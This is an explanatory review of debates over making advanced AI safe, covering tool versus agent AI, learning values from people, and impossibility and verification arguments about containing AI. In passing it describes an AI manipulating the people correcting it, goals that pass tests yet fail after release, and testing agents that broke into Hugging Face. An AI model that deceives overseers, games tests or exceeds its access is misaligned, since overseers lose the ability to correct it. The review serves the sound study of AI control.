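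Both sides made concessions. Yudkowsky said that a superhuman planner that did not modify itself and whose thoughts people could read was "not unthinkable", though hard to build. He admitted that he could not describe Karnofsky's tool formally either. He also planned to keep parts of his own AI readable, and expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total trouble. Karnofsky found it plausible that general AI would need methods unlike those of ordinary software. He accepted that the institute could not answer every criticism in advance, but thought it should have anticipated the stronger ones. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its leaders had often run it badly. He thought a Friendly AI team might well use tools in its research if it could find a safe way.

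Yudkowsky and Karnofsky did not settle whether building tools would make the institute's specialists unnecessary. Yudkowsky said he would hire nearly the same people to build a tool, because tools and agents both require someone who can tell from the mathematics what a system would do in the world. Karnofsky thought that if ordinary software development was safer, safety would depend mostly on the developers' care and skill, and it was unclear what an outside team of specialists would add.

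### A scenario with many steps

Karnofsky's third objection was about the future the institute had in mind. Its theory would matter if a machine far better than people at everything arrived fairly suddenly, had a utility function its makers could choose, and became too powerful to stop. Each added condition makes that future less likely. For example, if five independent conditions each have a 70% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is about 17%. Karnofsky did not do this calculation, but he estimated a probability of over 90% that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

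He thought specialised AIs would keep overtaking people in one field after another. By the time anyone could build a general AI, they might have changed the world so much that earlier theory was useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also thought friendliness might turn out to be inseparable from ability. As far as he knew, programmers could measure Watson's intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would, and Siri's only by how much it helped people. A system that did badly by these standards would not count as intelligent.

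Muehlhauser replied with a case that needed fewer assumptions. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks because people can copy and modify them so easily. The machines may not do what people like, but research can improve the odds that they will. That research should start early because it may take a long time and the market does not reward it. This case does not require an AI that rapidly improves itself. Even a sudden change could happen without one if computers became powerful enough for general AI long before anyone had written the software, because people could copy the software onto billions of machines once it existed. He also said that a Friendly AI team would study which approaches were likely to be relevant rather than commit to one.

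This makes it much more probable that some research on AI safety is worth doing, but only because it no longer specifies which research. It doesn't strengthen the case for developing a theory of utility functions in advance. Karnofsky similarly argued that donors can judge an organisation with a narrow task by its results, but that one that will do whatever reduces the risk from AI has to persuade them that its people are exceptionally capable. The institute had not persuaded him that its people were.

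### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) gave another reason why the tool argument had impressed him. He had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about giving AI the right values. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons they had not bothered to explain, and the distinction between tools and agents seemed a likely one. He then got to know researchers in AI and machine learning and saw how people received *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He also heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He came to believe that he should not look to any existing field, academic or otherwise, for the relevant expertise.

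Karnofsky had therefore lost a reason to think that somebody already had an answer to MIRI. He had not discovered that tools are impossible or no safer than agents, but the 2012 argument has to be judged without relying on experts who had stayed silent. When he changed his view, Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which made a grant to MIRI that year.

### Whether people will stop at tools

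Even if tools are safer than agents, it doesn't follow that people will build only tools. Muehlhauser credited Karnofsky with not arguing that everyone would be fine if they just built tools. He wrote that even if six teams are careful and build only tools, the seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. By Karnofsky's own definition, the instructions for a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, so the seventh team would have little more to do. Readers commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* added that people already let machines act wherever speed matters, as in automatic share trading and aircraft autopilots.

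Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed this into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a firm that removes the person will be faster and cheaper than one that does not. Branwen also argued, more originally, that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because learning and thinking involve choices of action too. A system can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which experiment to run. The methods that train a system to act well in the world can also train it to make these choices well. Allowing a system to make them already makes it a kind of agent, but it predicts worse if they are all forbidden.

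If Gwern is right, people who stay with tools will be at a disadvantage, even when they want only answers. His argument does not show that agents are safe, or that the choices a system makes while thinking must lead it to have aims for the outside world. A program that chooses which page of a library to read next is an agent only in a very limited sense.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, based his alternative on limits of this kind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a specific task with limited time and resources. One service might design a machine part and another might test the design. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single machine rewriting itself in pursuit of a lasting goal. Drexler expected people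 to still use agents, but he thought AI could provide very great general ability without concentrating it all in one agent with its own plans. He accepted that people could still use powerful services to do harm.

Drexler's proposal answers part of Gwern's argument, because a service can act quickly and still stop when its task is finished. It leaves open whether separate services can compete with one system that carries out a long project from start to finish. The products of 2026 only partly match what he described. People usually give AI agents limited tasks, as he expected, but a single general model now does work that he would have divided among many services.

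In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, and his colleagues returned to something closer to Karnofsky's tool. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it or to please anyone. One part of it produces theories that might account for the data and estimates how probable each theory is. Another part uses them all to answer questions:

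P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Bengio and his colleagues also suggested using the system to guard an agent, by estimating the chance that a proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Suppose a theory with probability 0.9 implies a 1% chance of harm, and a rival with probability 0.1 implies a 50% chance. Weighting each estimate by the probability of its theory gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. With a limit of 2%, the guard would block the action, although it would have allowed it based on the more probable theory alone.

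Some of Yudkowsky's questions about the explaining tool also apply to this design. Somebody has to say what counts as harm and find that concept inside theories that a machine has produced. A system that only predicts still needs a way to avoid self-fulfilling predictions. The paper is a research plan. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to carry it out, but none of the leading commercial models of late 2026 is a Scientist AI.

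The laboratories went on to build agents. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner described reasoning and agents as additions to the same line of technology that began with the early GPT models. Those early models were close to being tools, since they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. Developers later connected such models to programs that carry out the models' instructions and return the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can write software, run it, read the error messages and try again. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he helps design the company's policy for managing the risks of more capable models.

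This history supports Karnofsky on one point, that a system can have a great deal of general ability before anyone lets it act. It also shows how easily people let it act once there is money in doing so, which counters the claim that they would stop at tools. The claim that tools are safer still stands, and the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, by agents that OpenAI was testing, gives it some support. MIRI's decision to study agents therefore looks better than it did in 2012, but Karnofsky's answer to the race for power still applies: a theory helps only if developers in a hurry to sell agents are willing to wait for it and use it.

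## The critics who expected advanced AI to be trained rather than designed

Unlike Karnofsky, who wanted people to build a different kind of machine, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was trying to build a general AI himself. He expected to learn how to make it safe by studying the early versions. In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AI project, and for a time he held the title of the institute's Director of Research. When he later described his work online, people influenced by the institute filled the comments with warnings that he might kill everybody. He replied in an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010).

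### Learning AI ethics from early systems

The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who develops advanced AI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel had seen no clear written argument for this, so he reconstructed one in four steps.

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into something with little respect for them.
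3. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, the resulting AI will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the argument makes sense if its premises are true. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted the second because human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seem fairly robust. This is weak evidence about machines, since all those people had human brains. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong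 view on the fourth premise, and thought the odds would depend on features of the AI that researchers would identify by experimenting on early systems.

Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and household robots, and studying their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build a "Nanny" AI to watch over everyone. He thought human values were too fuzzy and changeable to write down as a formal goal, and that an AI would learn them best by dealing with people in real life, although nobody could guarantee the result. He also thought people would die if advanced AI were delayed, because it could help cure diseases.

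Goertzel's plan works only if early systems are similar enough to later ones for the lessons to apply, and if people can stop when those lessons are discouraging. He listed a pause among humanity's options, but in the same essay he wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. Three years later, one of the main subjects of a meeting was whether lessons from early systems would apply to later ones.

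### Must safety come first?

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy, namely Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic and now runs it. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, with a summary of the disagreements that all five had approved.

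Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to autopilot software, whose designers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee certain things about its behaviour. He thought the fastest route to general AI was probably a very different architecture, a massive improvised combination of machine learning and specialised programs. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of taking safety results to a project that had already built such a system. He thought its parts might be usable in a Friendly AI, but he did not think anyone could add safety to the whole afterwards.

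Steinhardt thought that the more technical research people did on safety, the later in development they could add it, and that building it in from the start would take the least research but much more outreach. Karnofsky accepted that the philosophical problems needed solving, but expected them to be far easier in a laboratory where "you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky replied that by the time researchers had such a laboratory, they might have too little time left to use it.

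Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to put a vision system as good as the human visual cortex into a Friendly AI if Google had built it with statistical methods that left nobody able to say exactly what happened inside. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" with it if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was nervous about opaque parts that choose actions, especially those that choose changes to the AI's own code, because a mistake there could permanently alter the AI's purpose.

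They were therefore closer on this point than MIRI's reputation for demanding proofs suggests. But Yudkowsky's answer assumes that engineers can separate the part of a system that perceives from the part that decides, and in the leading systems of 2026 one trained network largely does both.

### What a thousand successful tests can show

Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Everyone at the meeting agreed that a general AI would be much harder to make safe than a Mars rover. Amodei asked whether people should respond by trying harder for formal guarantees or by giving them up and thinking statistically.

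Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee "to do what the guarantee actually says". If every trial is an independent draw from the same barrel, a thousand successes are good evidence about the next draw. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.003 and n = 1,000, this probability is about 5%. A tester who sees 1,000 successes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%.

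Suppose the system always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up one in 100,000 of the cases that testers draw from. A thousand tests have a 99% chance of including none of these cases. The tester's bound is still correct, because the real failure rate under test conditions is 0.001%. But if the same situation makes up half of what the system meets after release, it will fail half the time. A million tests would probably have exposed the fault, but no number of tests will expose it if the situation cannot arise until the system is in use. Yudkowsky expected a machine that became far more capable than people to meet many such situations, because it would have new options.

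Yudkowsky's example was the smile-making AI of his 2004 paper, which would pass ten thousand tests as long as it could make people smile only by making them happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found such an AI implausible. To make people smile, they said, it would need a detailed understanding of people, so it would hardly confuse happiness with a smiley face. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference, but the programmers would misunderstand its goal because they had seen only its behaviour.

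Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first fail in harmless ways, because, for example, an AI trained in a game might make false assumptions about the world outside it. Yudkowsky agreed that poor understanding had kept AI harmless for sixty years, but he thought this protection would end as AI improved. He argued that an AI can notice and correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but that a wrong goal produces no predictions to check. If an error changed 10% of an AI's utility function, the other 90% would give the AI no reason to think anything was wrong.

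Steinhardt also argued that the world changes constantly, so a design that could not cope with change would break down long before it became superintelligent. He saw AI safety as continuous with ordinary engineering. In a conversation with Muehlhauser the following January, also summarised by MIRI (2014), he said he would explain AI safety to other researchers as avoiding unacceptable software errors while people rely more and more on autonomous systems. His argument about change gives good reason to expect advanced AI to remain competent in new conditions, but less reason to expect its goals to remain acceptable, since a system can pursue the wrong goal competently.

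Yudkowsky thought formal logic described the outside world badly. He wanted proofs only to protect an AI's goal while the AI rewrote its own code, the purpose he had given Karnofsky in 2012. If each change had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). This argument is much weaker for a system that people retrain, because they can examine each new version before using it.

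### Looking inside the system

If people can see how a system reaches its decisions, they do not have to rely on its behaviour alone. Amodei called such transparency the "linchpin" of the disagreement, and Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought.

They tested the idea with the hypothetical example of an AI that designs a protein factory to cure malaria. Yudkowsky imagined that the design also contained the beginnings of another AI, labelled a "malaria curing efficiency modulator" in an explanation too hard for users to follow. Amodei answered that a good readout would include the AI's predictions about the future, and that people should notice the extra AI because it would make those predictions look very different. This would help only if the predictions extended far enough ahead and covered the right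 things, and Yudkowsky pointed out that somebody might have limited the AI to short-term predictions as a safety measure.

They also disagreed about whether developers would make the effort to understand their methods. According to Yudkowsky, AI researchers look first for methods that work and try to understand them afterwards, and if that is hard, they give up and use them anyway. Steinhardt thought that finding methods and understanding them went together more than this, because programmers need some understanding to find their mistakes. Yudkowsky also believed that the old enthusiasm for mysterious neural networks had faded and that the networks had "lost". Steinhardt told him that "neural networks are the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right about which technique would win, but Yudkowsky's gloomier account of how people treat methods they don't understand has also proved largely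 correct.

### Learning to reason from people

If nobody can write down what people want, an AI might learn it from them. At the 2013 meeting Steinhardt described programs that watch an expert drive and infer the driver's goals. Such a program might learn that a smooth road is good, a slippery one worse and leaving the road very bad. Yudkowsky objected that people had already told the program which roads were slippery, so it hadn't had to form the concept itself. Steinhardt expected companies to have good reasons to go further as they gave AI more complicated goals. He knew of nobody working on the general problem, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years. That prediction came to look wrong in less than four years, because by 2017 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing papers on how to specify human values.

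Paul Christiano developed a more ambitious version of learning from people. He had helped develop the probabilistic logic that came out of MIRI's November 2012 workshop before moving towards machine learning. According to Filan's (2021) podcast interview with him, he eventually ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) used the name "learning to reason from humans" for a broad family of approaches based largely on Christiano's writing.

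In much of machine learning, developers reward a system for its results, and it finds its own way of producing them. Christiano proposed training the reasoning itself, using examples of how people think or their approval of how the system thinks. A medical system, for instance, would learn to weigh evidence as a good doctor does, whereas ordinary training might score it only on whether patients recovered. The system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps, each of which people would endorse. Dewey added that it could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with a person before acting.

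A person's reasoning is too limited for many tasks people would want an advanced AI to do. To overcome this limit, Christiano proposed capability amplification, in which many copies of a human-level reasoner each do a small part of a task and combine their work. The method depends on finding a way to divide the task without losing the reasoner's ability or good intentions.

Christiano thought an imperfect understanding of human wishes would be enough. Even with a very vague understanding of people, the system would know that they would not approve of an AI killing its user. He described the right interpretation of what people want as "surrounded by a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". An AI that started anywhere in the crater would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user's corrections would gradually bring it closer to the right interpretation.

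This directly answers the claim that losing a small part of human values loses nearly everything. But it requires that the AI, from the start, not manipulate the people correcting it. At the 2013 meeting Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would have no reason to form the concept of manipulation. It would more naturally learn a category of whatever gets people to agree, which includes all the ways of fooling them. Steinhardt replied that a system that predicts people well would distinguish agreement after careful thought from agreement after an emotional appeal. That seems right, but he acknowledged that having the concept would not by itself make the system act on it. That would depend on the training, and a trainer who rewards approval may be rewarding either kind of agreement.

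### Had anyone looked hard enough for the flaws?

Dewey gave MIRI's theory only about a one-in-ten chance of being significantly helpful and thought having AI systems learn from people was considerably more promising. This approach suited the AI research of the time, and he expected failures in earlier systems to reveal at least some of the missing theory. He accepted that some dangerous failures might appear only in very capable systems.

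Wei Dai, commenting on Dewey's essay, worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their objections, and Christiano seemed to be the only person available to defend it. As an example of a difficulty that newcomers to the idea might miss, Dai said that an AI whose human overseers forbid a dangerous technique may be unable to compete with AIs whose owners allow it.

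Christiano agreed with the basic point but said his proposal was also easier to criticise because he was already writing code for parts of it. He thought the problems people had found in it would appear in MIRI's approach too, and gave three examples.

- **Reliability:** an ideal method of learning from evidence, such as the one inside AIXI, can go wrong in ways similar to a trained network.
- **Dividing up thought:** MIRI would also have to break thinking into small, safe steps. Its steps would have to be simple enough to run directly on a computer, such as a single logical deduction, while Christiano's could be anything a person can do.
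- **Defining what people want:** critics had attacked his definitions of what a person would conclude after long reflection. He thought coherent extrapolated volition had escaped similar attacks because it was too vague for anyone to make them.

If he was right, researchers should work on the difficulties that both approaches share before decision theory or self-reference. Dai accepted the third comparison but pointed out that people had criticised Yudkowsky's proposal for exactly this vagueness. He resisted the other two. He thought the remedy for an unreliable ideal method of learning was to find a better ideal, whereas engineers working on trained systems would be adding repairs. MIRI also wanted to design an agent with a definite utility function, and instructions for such an agent may be useless to a person who has no such function.

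Dai's complaint about scrutiny is a reason to be less confident in Christiano's approach, but it doesn't make MIRI's more likely to work. Developers later widely adopted training on human approval, which supports Dewey's claim that it suited the field. But they often apply it to a system's answers, and approving an answer is a much weaker safeguard than approving each step of the reasoning behind it.

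### Is there a compact theory to find?

One question underlying these disputes, raised by Ngo (2018) in *Realism about rationality*, is whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and physicists can use this definition for any moving object. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

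Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, thought that many people around MIRI treated intelligence like momentum, as something a simple theory could describe, and he was sceptical of this view. He did not count AIXI as such a theory, just as he would not count particle physics as a simple theory of biology. If intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness, which is too messy for a simple theory, people may be able to produce it by training without ever having a short description of how it works.

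One defender of MIRI's work replied that his own view was closer to fitness, but that the case for the research depended little on which view was right, because people might need to understand good reasoning even if the theory turned out to be complicated. Another reply was that biologists have useful mathematics despite having no equation for fitness. In the simplest model, a gene whose carriers leave 1% more offspring takes about 920 generations to spread from 1% of a population to 99%. The model shows what follows from such an advantage, but not which genes have it. A theory of agents might similarly describe what happens to any system with a given goal, while experiments would be needed to find out what goal a particular system has.

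A third reply was a thought experiment about two groups of early astronomers. One group is sure that the planets follow a simple rule and guesses that they move in circles. The other says that nature is too complicated for a simple rule. Kepler later found that the orbits are very nearly ellipses, so the first group would have been wrong about the rule but right to look for one. The example shows that a wrong first theory can be worth having, but it doesn't help decide whether intelligence follows a simple rule, because planetary motion turned out to have one.

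Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* suggests that the argument has been hard to settle partly because people do not agree on what they disagree about. Ngo later said that one of his follow-up comments expressed the idea better than the original post. In an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that general intelligence clearly needs memory and some kind of planning, but that nobody could yet say which combinations of such parts are enough. He has since moved some way towards expecting general principles. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", applying to large systems as well as small ones, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment.

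## The critics who hold that safety cannot be proved

Goertzel doubted that a proof was necessary for a safe AI, and Karnofsky doubted that it would be sufficient. Other critics argued that such a proof was impossible. The essay *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* presents this as an intuition. Its author could see no way to prove that a superintelligent system would be friendly "everywhere and always". Several writers have since argued that mathematics supports the intuition, usually starting with a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

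### Rice's theorem

Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. "Behaviour" here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, regardless of how its code is written, and a behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, nobody can write a checker that takes any program and always answers correctly whether some input would make that program output the word "fire". The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting.

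The proof relies on Turing's earlier result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always decide this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if p would halt, and halts if p would run forever. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

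If a checker C could always decide whether a program ever outputs "fire", it could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether some program T halts on an input I, we could write a new program N that ignores its own input, runs T on I, and then outputs "fire". N outputs "fire" exactly when T halts on I, so running C on N would solve the halting problem. C therefore cannot exist either. The same construction works for any other non-trivial behaviour.

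### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; a version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no checker can correctly decide whether every program will harm people. Their program HaltHarm runs a program T on an input I and, if T halts, carries out an instruction that harms humans. A checker that could always tell whether HaltHarm is harmful could therefore tell whether T halts, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that. They then assumed that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and concluded that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing one.

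The theorem about harm is correct, but it proves less about containment than the paper's title suggests. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if some strategy stops it when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. A more cautious strategy could allow only those programs that it can prove harmless. Rice's theorem implies that this strategy will block some harmless programs, but not that it will ever let a harmful one through.

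The step from simulating any program to behaving like any program is also doubtful. Suppose an interpreter can run every possible program but deletes everything except digits from the output. It is still easy to prove that it never prints a letter. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such a design by assuming that the machine's language contains an instruction for harming people, but a designer can choose whether to include one.

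They rejected the reply that people could limit themselves to programs of a restricted, provable kind. A superintelligence, they wrote, would take the state of the world as its input and be written in a language that can express any computation. They illustrated the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 2016 nobody knew the busy beaver for machines with five working states, because nobody had been able to prove that about forty such machines never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although no general method exists for busy beavers of every size.

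Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the broadest claim. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he gathered limits from many fields and argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI in any useful sense. He imagined a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. A car that works out what the passenger wants might drive on to a rest stop, and one that acts entirely on its own judgement might take him to a gym for his health. As the car becomes less likely to misread an order, the passenger has less control over it. Yampolskiy also pointed out that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not prove that the problem has no solution.

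Whether these critics are right depends largely on how strong a kind of control they have in mind. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. People in other fields manage with less. Programmers who write a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, since otherwise they could play as well as it does, but they can prove that all its moves will be legal.

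### Choosing a program that can be checked

The main reply to Rice's theorem is that it concerns arbitrary programs, while a designer can choose one that people can check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this reply to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that a "judge" already exists, a function that approves or rejects an AI's output for a given input. No program can decide, for every AI, whether the judge would always approve. But engineers can start with a few components proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that keep the result acceptable. This gives an unlimited number of provably acceptable systems, though it leaves out many others.

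The simplest method is to place the judge between the AI and the world. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock answer already known to pass. This works with any AI that always halts, and an ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. In principle, people could also test such a network on every input. But an input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Judging only the outputs that occur takes much less computation.

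The guarantee fails once developers run the network in a loop, as they do to turn language models into agents. The loop may never end, and a judge that approves each step has not approved their combined effect. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Halting would let a computer check alignment in principle, but they acknowledge that it does not make an AI aligned. The hardest part, writing the judge, remains to be done.

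Verified software shows that the reply also works in practice. Researchers proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They wrote it in C, which can express any computation, so using such a language does not make proof impossible. Between 2012 and 2017 the American military research agency DARPA paid for verified flight-control software, some of it for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

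Such proofs have taken a lot of work. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on verification, put the work of verifying seL4 at 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year. AI is now reducing that work. She cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The AI does not have to be trustworthy, because a small, separate program checks each proof. This check also weakens an old objection from *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, that a proof of friendliness might contain a mistake.

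CompCert, Xavier Leroy's compiler for translating C programs into machine instructions, shows that software can fail even when its proof is correct. Leroy proved that the instructions do what the C program specifies. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and many other compilers on randomly generated programs. They found errors in the optimising stages of every compiler except CompCert. But CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format, because the formal description of the processor had left out that limit.

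### A proof about a model of the world

A processor is about the easiest physical thing to describe formally, because engineers designed it from a written specification. Any proof that an AI is safe in the world also needs a description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) made this requirement explicit. Its approach has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted developers to bear the burden of proof once a system passes some threshold of risk or ability.

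One form of evidence is a score that measures how close a system is to disaster. Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a chemical tank that starts ten degrees below a dangerous temperature. According to the world model, the temperature falls by one degree each minute with probability 2/3 and rises by one degree with probability 1/3. When the tank is d degrees below the danger level, let its score be

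V = 1/2ᵈ

The score V halves when the tank cools by a degree and doubles when it warms by one, so its expected value a minute later is (2/3)(V/2) + (1/3)(2V) = V. Because the score never rises on average, is never negative, and equals 1 at the danger level, the chance of ever reaching that level is at most the starting score, 1/1024. Nobody has to understand how the AI makes its choices, as long as a checker can confirm the odds at every temperature, so this kind of proof could cover a trained network whose workings are opaque.

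But the odds come from the world model. If the temperature really rises half the time, the tank is certain to reach the danger level eventually. The proof is still valid, but only for a tank with the odds the model assumes.

Engineers can protect themselves by using a deliberately loose model, which covers everything the real system might do and more. A looser model is more likely to cover the system's true behaviour, but engineers can prove less with it. If the model allows the chance of a rise to be anything up to 40%, a similar score, (2/3)ᵈ, limits the danger to about 1.7%, roughly 18 times the original figure. If the model allows up to 50%, no useful guarantee remains.

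Critics think this trade-off is hopeless for the systems that matter most. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's reply to both men, asked how anyone could build a loose but reliable model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allows for any human reaction would include the real one, but an AI held to that model could not be allowed to speak to people.

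Some critics attack a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme, replied to Dickson that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so nobody has to guarantee a failure rate of zero. This answers the objection that the approach demands certainty, but not the objection about models, because the probability is calculated from the model, as in the tank example.

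Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described another way to connect proofs with trained systems in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted the learned algorithm into Python code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. Addition also has an exact specification that everybody accepts, whereas "do no harm" does not.

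### The British programme changes course

The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, Dalrymple, planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions. In April 2025 nine teams received funding to develop applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes one team's plan to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

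The plan lasted less than two years. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose AI would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids. Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely".

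By late 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was building tools that AI agents can use to write and prove software, and spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The work is due to end in 2027. The programme changed because AI advanced faster than it did and the political agreement it depended on did not appear, not because of an impossibility theorem or a failed proof.

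The programme's new aim is different and easier to reach. It now mainly proves things about the software that AI produces, and much less about the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds supported this kind of work but said it was no substitute for AI safety research. Ammann's plan partly supports his view, since it lists as an open question whether the leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. Secure software could still limit the damage a badly behaved AI does.

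### How much agreement costs

Some newer results concern the resources alignment would require rather than whether it is possible. They build on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed in 2005 that two honest, rational people with the same initial beliefs can approximately agree on a question after a fairly short exchange, however much each of them knows. Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends this to N agents, some human and some artificial, who must agree on M objectives. They succeed if, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, their estimates for every objective differ by at most a small amount ε.

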